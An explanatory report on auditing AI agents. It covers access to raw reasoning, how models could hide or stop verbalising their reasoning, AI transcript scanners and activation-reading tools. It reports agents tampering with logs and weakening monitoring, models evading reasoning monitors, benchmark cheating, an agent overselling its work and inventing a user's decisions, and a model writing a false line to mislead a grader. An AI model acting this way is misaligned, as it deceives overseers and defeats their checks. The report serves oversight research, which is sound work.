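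A few specialist evaluators have seen raw reasoning, each by agreement with the developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of frontier risks covering February and March 2026, and the participating companies shared internal models and their raw reasoning with it. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access where this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective, which leaves the company to judge what is proportionate.

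UK AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the main developers, which can include conditions. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process its raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. AISI also had to rely on reviewer models from the same family as the model under test, which are the most likely to share its blind spots.

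Even evaluators who work inside a company can find their access narrower than they expected. Apollo Research was due to send six people to OpenAI for four months. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had limited the evaluation to one part of the training of a single model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an Arabic news report. An OpenAI employee replied that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model. The dispute is about access in general rather than reasoning text, but it shows that the wording of an access agreement can matter a great deal.

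Davies and Bearman propose giving four kinds of qualified third party access to raw, unsummarised reasoning: embedded evaluators, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. A banking supervisor could presumably qualify as part of a government, but the rejected applicant would not qualify and would have to rely on someone else having read the text.

### Why the text may not stay readable

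The strongest objection to giving auditors the full written reasoning is that it may not stay readable. Nobody designed it as a record for auditors. It is readable because of how developers currently build and train models, and they could change either for reasons unrelated to auditing. Many supporters of the position share this worry. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who now works at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability and as saying that reading the reasoning currently has no good substitute.

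UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* is the broadest study of the problem. It combines 25 expert interviews with a literature review and analysis by Taylor and colleagues. They call written reasoning the most informative signal that monitors currently have, and describe monitoring actions alone as an insufficient minimum. They also identify more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and rate each for likelihood and severity. A rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. These ratings are judgements, and the report treats any single pathway as uncertain. Its central claim is that oversight will probably weaken overall unless somebody intervenes.

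Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make it less informative. Suppose a developer catches a model writing "I'll fake the test result" and penalises such sentences during training. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer faking results, or by faking them without writing about it. If the penalty depends only on the text, training rewards both equally. Pressure can also be indirect. OpenAI notes that limiting the length of reasoning gives models an incentive to write less.

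A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning can hide things more easily. In March 2026 this looked like a minor concern. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that researchers gave more than 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models complied less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", but it used the word, noted that it had done so, and then used it four more times.

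Six months later, GPT-6 Astra obeyed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* takes these figures from OpenAI's own tests. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning.

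A model can control what it writes in its reasoning without using that ability to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring. AISI found that recent models can leave out specified content when told to, but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Its report gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

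More of the reasoning could also move into activations, where nobody can read it directly, for example if models get more done in each forward pass. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. The estimate is roughly 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted, as its median forecast, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028, and had estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. Astra passed 7 minutes in 2026 and may have passed 30.

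Changing a model's architecture can also keep more of its reasoning out of the text. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. If it runs 80 layers four times, the longest chain of steps that can stay out of the text grows from 80 to 320. Media reports say that Astra uses a looped design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, according to Davies and Bearman. More radical designs pass activations from step to step without turning them into words. The only confirmed examples are experimental. AISI's experts disagreed about whether such latent reasoning will become dominant.

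A looped model's written reasoning can still be useful to auditors. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a small looped model's responses to identical prompts at loop depths of 4, 6 and 8. In several hand-picked examples, the final answer became shorter at greater depth and no longer mentioned the cue in the prompt that the model had used, but the reasoning still mentioned it. An auditor who read only the final answers in those examples would have missed the cue.

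Memory is the third pathway. An agent that works for days keeps notes, which it currently writes in text, like its messages to other agents. Developers could replace the notes with vectors, which are lists of numbers like activations and might hold more information in less space. An auditor who opened the loan agent's memory would then find numbers instead of a sentence about the applicant. *Loss of Oversight* treats this as a future risk.

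### What the 2026 tests found

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. That finding came from two training runs, and OpenAI warned that larger ones might behave differently. It reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The decline has apparently continued. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative.

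In AISI's December tests, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Such remarks are useful to an auditor, who would otherwise not know that the model suspected a test. But they also make it harder to assume that the model would reason or act the same way if it thought nobody was watching.

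OpenAI reported that agents running on Astra tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered its reasoning record. The reasoning exposed attempts to corrupt the other records, which is a case for keeping it.

AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the downward trends will reverse on their own.

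### Proposed safeguards

Supporters answer that developers can choose to preserve readable reasoning, and that its fragility is a reason to act soon. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong direct training pressure on the reasoning and will publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models. Training can still put indirect pressure on the reasoning, and Astra's monitorability fell while OpenAI had this aim.

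Developers could also have models write out more of their reasoning. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being much easier to monitor. It calls the extra computing cost and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". A bank processing fifty loan applications a day could afford the extra computing more easily than a company serving millions of requests.

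Asking a model follow-up questions after the fact can also help. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and let the monitor read the new reasoning. Monitorability improved, most of all for models that had originally reasoned little. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. An auditor who can question the loan agent should therefore also ask for the reasoning behind its replies.

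Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five kinds of evidence with each release or each quarter:

- whether outsiders can get the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture;
- how readable the reasoning is, on a scale from 0 to 4;
- how it scores on a set of faithfulness tests;
- how much harmful behaviour evades the monitor;
- how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the actions.

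A review of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already disclose rated all three as complete on the last of five items and partial on the other four. Each company uses its own tests, so outsiders can't reliably compare the results or reproduce them without the raw text.

Other proposals deal with architecture. Greenblatt and colleagues, whom Davies and Bearman cite, want developers to report a model's opaque serial depth and have outsiders verify it. Opaque serial depth is the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. In the simple example above, it was 80 layer-steps, or 320 with looping. Shah and Dragan would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning does not make models harder to monitor, and they suggest that regulation might be needed to preserve transparent designs.

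Disclosure alone may not be enough, and Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure may not be either. OpenAI published Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism for it and released the model anyway. A company that gives up a more efficient design also cannot be sure that its competitors will do the same, which is an argument for a common rule. Inc. Russia reports that AISI plans to publish draft industry standards that cover the monitoring of frontier models, but these will be voluntary.

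## The case for letting AI read the logs and report to people

An auditor who obtains a model's full written reasoning still needs time to read it. Several organisations that build or use software for this purpose think AI should do most of the reading. Transluce, a research organisation, makes a tool called Docent. UK AISI and the software developer Meridian Labs make another, Inspect Scout. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, built its own tool to search for cheating in its tests. They argue that only a machine can read every transcript, and that people can check what it finds because each finding refers to particular lines.

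Some logs are too long for one person to read in full. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) cites evaluation runs of 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. Reading even 100 million tokens would take one person about 5,200 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

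The second claim depends on what the AI reviewer reports. If it returned only "no misconduct found", an auditor could accept or reject the verdict but not examine it. A more useful finding would be that the loan agent told the bank in message 212 that it had verified the applicant's income, but never called the verification tool. The auditor could check this by opening message 212 and searching the log for a call to the tool.

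### What a score leaves out

In most published uses, these tools check tests of AI agents, which usually report the share of tasks an agent solved. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody can interpret that share without knowing how the agent succeeded or why it failed.

Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test in which an agent must follow an airline's policy while a second model plays the customer. They measured how often each of 13 models could solve a task five times out of five. Using Docent, they gave AI reviewers the full prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the agent's answer deserved to pass. They then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty: the official answer broke the airline's own policy in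 nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in another eight. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The search by Kirgis and colleagues may have been better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them, because they developed their criteria by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed. But the logs also revealed a difference that correcting the scores would not show. On tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their scores were roughly equal.

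### How evaluators build a scanner

A scanner is an AI reviewer or text search that looks for one defined thing across many transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one. The paper has authors from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and Meridian Labs, among others, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* notes that some of its advice comes from the centre's own search for cheating. The paper follows one scanner from start to finish. Models had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking puzzles, and the team wanted to know whether they had failed the puzzles or refused to do them.

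The team first put the logs into a database, removed empty and incomplete runs and standardised the labels, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models. This cleaning can affect the result. If the loan agent tended to crash on certain applications, an auditor who removed incomplete runs would also remove the evidence of those crashes.

Next, somebody has to read a sample of the transcripts by hand. Dubois and colleagues, who warn that people are tempted to skip this, recommend mixing long and short transcripts, passes and failures, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. In the hacking tests, the readers found agents that called a key step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

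The team could then define what to look for. It began with a text search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed refusals in other words. It therefore switched to a language model and gave it four categories:

- no refusal;
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but still makes meaningful progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so;
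- critical refusal, where it refuses persistently and never tries.

Writing the scanner mostly means writing instructions for the reviewer model. Good instructions define each category, give examples of what does and doesn't count, supply facts missing from the transcript, such as the intended solution, and require an explanation before the verdict. The team tried its scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more, and found that the model sometimes kept working on the hacking puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so the instructions had to make clear that its job was only to grade.

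The team then compared the scanner with human labels on 400 transcripts. The scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether the model had refused at all. F1 combines the share of real refusals that a scanner catches with the share of its flags that are right. The scanner also chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time.

The comparison still exposed a gap in the definitions, which did not cover cases where a model gave up on a puzzle and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. The team added this behaviour to the definition of "indirect refusal" and tested the scanner on the labelled set again. A scanner tends to look better than it is when tested on the examples that prompted its last revision, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on labels that were not used to write it. Refusals are also a relatively objective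 target, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, so a score near 1 here is weak evidence of how well a scanner would detect something subtler.

It makes sense to run the scanner on all the transcripts only after that. People should then check some of the transcripts it flagged, to find false alarms, and some that it didn't, which is the only way to find what it missed. Ideally, they label these transcripts without knowing whether the scanner flagged them.

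### Scout, citations and long transcripts

The team built its scanner with Inspect Scout, which is free and open-source. The tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, describes the same two kinds of scanner, one based on text search and the other on a language model. Text search takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it suits searches for fixed phrases such as error messages. Scout can scan thousands of transcripts and automatically compare the results with any human labels the user supplies.

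Scout numbers the messages in a transcript before passing them to the model, and the model cites those numbers in its explanation so the user can go straight from a finding to the message. Citations also seem to improve the findings. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes describe content that isn't in the transcript, and that requiring them to cite the relevant section reduces this. A citation doesn't prove that the message supports the finding, so somebody still has to read the message.

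Some transcripts are too long for a model to read in one pass, and models tend to miss things in the middle of long texts even when everything fits. The usual remedy is to split the transcript and scan each piece separately. This works well for a fault contained in one message, such as a failed command, but badly for contradictions between distant messages. If the loan agent's income check fails in the first piece and the agent reports success in the fourth, neither piece looks wrong by itself. An auditor could instead have the scanner list every check and claim in each piece, then have a model compare the lists.

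### Search, summaries and clusters in Docent

Scanners need a definition of what to look for, but an auditor often starts with a vague question, such as what usually goes wrong with the loan agent. Docent can help explore such questions. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes an investigation as a series of query steps and reading steps. A query step selects transcripts or earlier results by fixed rules, without a language model. A reading step gives the selected material to a language model with a written instruction.

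In Transluce's own example, a query selects 100 transcripts, and a separate model call for each one summarizes the agent's mistakes in a sentence or two. A second query gathers the summaries, and a final model call clusters them into five to ten categories. The user can repeat the clustering within a category until the groups are specific enough to act on. For the loan agent, a broad group such as "misread the credit report" might split into defaults that belonged to someone else and debts the applicant had already repaid. The auditor could then write a scanner for each type of error and count how often it occurs across all the transcripts.

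Users normally describe what they want to an AI coding agent, which writes the steps of the plan for them. According to Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), coding agents may misread data or pick examples that support a misleading story, and the final report doesn't show these mistakes. Docent therefore displays every step with its instructions and results, and users can require their approval before a reading step runs. Transluce says it took about 15 minutes to find cases of cheating this way among 200 successful runs on SWE-rebench, a programming test.

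Docent's reports cite the runs behind each claim, but Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains that each step can cite only the items passed directly into it. In the example above, the clustering model reads 100 summaries and no transcripts, so an auditor who doubts a category has to trace it back through the plan to the summaries and then to the transcripts. If a summary left out the sentence about the applicant's postcode, no later step that reads only the summaries can restore it.

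Many specialists use Docent. Transluce says in its funding appeal, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, that more than 25 organisations have used it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and government evaluators.

### Mapping a single run of 13 million tokens

A single enormous transcript is hard to follow. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool built on Scout that places a whole run on a timeline. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues tried it on an agent that had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, launched sub-agents 79 times and generated about 13 million tokens, most of them from the sub-agents.

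Some layers of the timeline come straight from the log, such as the moments when a human operator sent a message or a sub-agent started. Others come from a language model, which gave each of the main agent's 580 outputs one label for the kind of research activity. It labelled only two outputs "hypothesising" and 56 "reflecting". Reviewing and writing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens that the analysis attributed to new work.

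This suggests that the agent polished its paper but had few ideas. But Pilditch and colleagues point out that, because each output could have only one label, the scanner may have missed hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. The timeline doesn't show which explanation is right, but each label links to its source, so a researcher can read the relevant outputs without searching through millions of tokens.

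The model labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of outputs. Repeated labelling shows which labels are unstable, but not which are correct, because a model that misapplies a category can do so all five times, and different models could make the same mistake. Checking correctness requires comparing the labels with something outside the models, normally labels from human experts, which this case study didn't have.

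### Broken tests and overstated success

These tools have been especially good at finding broken test environments. Transluce introduced Docent with the example of InterCode, a test of hacking ability, where the tool revealed that agents were calling software packages that hadn't been installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so anyone relying on the original score would have underestimated what the model could do. This is strong evidence for the method because Transluce fixed the suspected fault and measured the effect.

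In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Transluce investigated the drop and attributed it to time-outs, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%.

Faults can also make a test too easy. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research by running the original code. Mohl and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to train a model, plot the results and report the labels of two lines on the graph. The labels were already written in the plotting script, so the agent read them and never ran the code. The scanner cited the messages in which the agent opened the script.

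Scanners can be used on ordinary work as well as tests. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 real programming sessions. One behavior it measures is "overselling", where an agent's account would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than it was. The researchers had a model draft the definition and rewrote it by hand where needed. They tried the definition on 100 random sessions and read the cases marked as severe. They then had a second model argue against each severe finding and reviewed the disagreements.

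The study found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. In one, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned a blank answer sixteen times. The agent invented a choice each time and saved the results to a file as the user's decisions. An auditor who saw only that file would have had no reason to doubt it. Most of the checking was done to remove false alarms from the severe cases, so the true rate could well be higher.

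### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI's search for cheating is a good example of looking for something rare. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results for the centre in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. They searched old transcripts from three sets of tests. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, each with a secret string to find. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real faults in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, they must exploit a known security flaw, and CAISI uses its own partly private version.

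CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method. Three AI reviewers read each transcript with a list of known ways to cheat on the test, the original score and the intended solution. Each reviewer reported any cheating it found, with a justification, message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful case of cheating it reported.

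The first versions of the reviewers were deliberately "overzealous". They might, for example, flag every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but can't review cases they never see. CAISI then read the flags and tightened the definitions. The reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions, since many of the puzzles hide the answer in unusual places and an honest solution can look suspicious.

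| Test | How models cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the secret string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the checks without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

All four figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They also count only cheating that produced a successful solution. The absolute numbers are small. On SWE-bench Verified, five models attempted 498 tasks once each, and CAISI identified two successful cases of cheating by OpenAI's o3 and five by its o4-mini. A person who read 60 of those 2,490 transcripts at random would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any of the seven.

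Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess a secret string without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none succeeded. These guesses don't affect the score, but an auditor studying how a model behaves when it is stuck would want to know about them.

Because of these findings, CAISI now runs its programming tests without internet access and has made the rules in its prompts more precise. The clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

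### What a flag is worth

Suppose the bank's loan agent has handled 10,000 applications. In 20 of them it told the bank that it had verified the applicant's income when it hadn't. A scanner catches 90% of these bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which gives roughly these results:

| | Bad | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,780 | 9,782 |
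| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 218 flags, about 8%, are correct. The scanner wrongly flags only 2% of clean transcripts, but there are 499 clean transcripts for every bad one, so false alarms outnumber real cases. If the bank reported all 218 flags as false claims without checking them, it would overstate the problem about elevenfold.

The scanner is still very useful. At about half an hour per transcript, a person could read all 218 flagged transcripts in roughly 110 hours, compared with 5,200 hours for the whole set, and would find 18 of the 20 bad cases. A random sample of the same size would contain less than one bad case on average. A second AI reviewer could reduce the work further. If it cleared nine in ten of the false alarms and kept all the real cases, 38 flags would remain, and nearly half of them would be real cases.

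The auditor doesn't know that there are 20 bad transcripts. After reading the flags, the auditor knows of 18 and has to estimate how many the scanner missed. Suppose a person reads 300 of the unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and all are clean. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts were bad, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 98, could still be bad.

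The scanner missed two bad transcripts, but no one could tell that from the sample alone. Based on the sample, the scanner might have caught all the bad transcripts, or only 18 of 116 (about 16%). To lower the upper limit on missed bad transcripts from 98 to about 10, someone would have to read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find no bad ones.

The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean transcripts read. Mohl and colleagues make a similar calculation but allow for missed faults. They estimate that ruling out a fault rate above 5% requires reading about 75 transcripts and finding no faults if human readers catch 80% of them, or about 120 if a scanner catches half. The same correction would raise the bank's upper limit from 98 to about 120 if its human readers caught only 80% of faults.

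Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring a scanner's catch rate directly takes about 100 confirmed bad cases. At the loan agent's rate of one bad case in 500, finding that many at random would mean reading about 50,000 transcripts. Evaluators can instead create bad cases by altering a task so that a known fault occurs. Mohl and colleagues did this while developing their scanners but prudently left the artificial cases out of their results, since a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one.

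The 90% and 2% in the example are optimistic compared with their results. Their best scanner looked for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. It caught 93% of the cases that people had identified, but it also wrongly flagged 14% of the rest. At those rates the bank would face about 1,400 false alarms, and little more than 1% of the flags would be right. Their weakest scanner, which looked for tool failures, caught 17% of cases. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output when they labelled the test transcripts, which may have made them agree with the scanners more than they otherwise would.

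Using two scanners can help, but the auditor has to choose which kind of error to reduce. Mohl and colleagues used two models to look for answers that the test environment had leaked. Counting a flag from either model caught 75% of these cases and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. A stricter rule that largely required the models to agree caught 39% and wrongly flagged 4%. An auditor looking for rare but serious misconduct would usually prefer the first rule, even though it leaves more flagged logs to read.

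### Who checks the AI reviewer

Somebody has to check an AI reviewer's output, and if another model does it, somebody has to check that model too. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that makes a poor agent may still make a competent reader. Their argument is persuasive for narrow questions, such as whether the loan agent ever called the income tool. It is less persuasive when the reviewer has to judge expert work, and AI reviewers have well-documented failures even on simpler material. Having people check a sample ends the chain of models checking models, although people also make mistakes.

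Pilditch and colleagues warn that whoever runs the analysis chooses the reviewer model, the definition, the size of the transcript pieces and the statistics. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can produce a finding that nobody else would reach. An analyst who wanted to clear the loan agent could adjust the definition of a false claim until few cases remained. They recommend keeping the transcripts, instructions, settings and results so that another evaluator can inspect every judgement, even if running the same models again produces different labels.

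Outsiders can make such checks only if they have the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs from their evaluations by default, with personal data removed and access restricted where necessary. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench, which publishes the logs behind its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's history, outsiders could use those logs to assess how much this had affected the rankings.

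Even a perfect scanner can find only what is in the transcripts. If the postcode influenced a refusal but didn't appear in the loan agent's reasoning, the scanner would have no line to cite as evidence of that influence.

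## The case for translating a model's internal activity into words

If the postcode made the loan agent more likely to refuse but the transcript doesn't show this, the influence must still have passed through the activations. Some researchers, many of them at Anthropic, therefore want to translate activations into ordinary language that an auditor can read.

Translating a model's activations into words might reveal intent that its output does not, as in an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a task forbade macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Its written output gave no reason for the line. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that a translation of the model's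 activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. A careful reader of the script could have spotted the macro and the false statement, but would have had to guess whether the model had made a mistake or was trying to deceive. The translation, if accurate, points to deception.

### Earlier ways to read activations

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used a language model to label individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2. They showed the labelling model passages that strongly activated a neuron, and it described what the passages had in common. They then scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), the OpenAI team acknowledged that this test can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that occurs alongside it. For example, a neuron that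 responds to the euro sign could be labelled "debt", and the label could score well until someone tested it on passages about loans in pounds.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. These tools are trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a learned list of features, not to choose features that people can understand. Someone still has to inspect the text that activates each feature and name it.

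Even an accurately named entry may have little effect on the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small version of GPT-2 as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some entries responded strongly to one particular name, but when Munigety switched off fifteen of them at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the test sentences. Similarly, an auditor who found a "postcode" entry active during the refusal would have shown only that the model represented the postcode.

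Attribution graphs go further by mapping which entries influence which others on the way to an output. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph showed an entry for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that entry and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the graph was right about Texas, because otherwise the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

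The drawback of these graphs is the labour they require. Anthropic estimated that each one took a few hours of human work, even for prompts only tens of words long. At three hours each, the bank's fifty daily applications would take 150 hours of specialist time, and loan files are much longer than those prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

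### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026 to provide readable text without this work. Slava Chalnev, an independent researcher, arrived at a very similar design at about the same time. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor is meant to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

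Suppose an auditor wants to examine the loan agent just before it writes "refuse". The auditor runs the application through the agent's model and saves the activation at one layer for the last token. The verbalizer then receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. At a marked place in this prompt, the software inserts the saved activation where the numbers for a token would normally go. The verbalizer continues the prompt as any language model would, writing four or five short passages.

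The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a final formula converts its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's guess, the error is:

‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The software calculates the error by subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. With lists of only two numbers, an original of (0.6, 0.8) and a guess of (0.8, 0.6) would give an error of 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average error over a large number of activations.

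Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA with a crude alternative that always guesses the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA ÷ average error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.40 and the NLA's error is 0.12, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an NLA that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

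Training has two stages. The first, called a warm start, teaches a copy of the model the task from examples, because without this training it writes nonsense when given an activation in its prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

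In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions without needing examples, and the reconstructor uses them to approximate the original activations. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce text that leads to a small reconstruction error, and the reconstructor improves at the same time. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

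The descriptions also became more informative during this stage, though sometimes only slightly. When graders used the Opus 4.6 descriptions to classify the text the model had been reading, their accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

### Why the text could be unreadable or false

The error formula compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the description is true or whether a person can understand it. If the verbalizer wrote "blue blue seven" for every refused loan and the reconstructor learned what that meant, the pair could score well. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while the FVE went up.

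The warm start gets the verbalizer writing normal English, and a penalty during the second stage discourages it from drifting far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the English hid a private code. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructor still did almost as well. These changes should have destroyed any code that depended on the exact wording.

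Making the descriptions true is harder. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained two NLAs on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one a normal warm start. For the other, they had Claude write descriptions that were related to each text but false. After the second stage, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the other had 0.68. Another Claude model judged only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims about the text to be accurate, and 0.7% of the other's.

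A few true fragments in each description probably account for most of the FVE. Both NLAs usually quoted the last token correctly, and that part of a description contributes most to the reconstruction. The experiment shows that a good FVE is almost no guarantee that the text is true, though it used a small model and relatively little training data, and Anthropic's own NLAs are far more accurate.

Zhang and Turner also found that training can remove some kinds of nonsense. In another test, they ended every warm-start description with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The second stage removed that sentence in fewer than 100 rounds, presumably because text that never changes takes up space without helping to identify an activation.

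### Asking a set question instead

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's question about an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review was positive, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after a passage.

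The oracles could then do tasks they had not been trained on. In one test, the target models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations. Training an oracle also takes fairly little compute, at 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an eight-billion-parameter model.

An oracle suits an auditor who already suspects something, such as that the loan agent guessed the applicant's nationality. But the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that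 an oracle was barely better than chance at predicting which of two answers a model was about to give, and that it made up numbers when asked for the answer to a sum.

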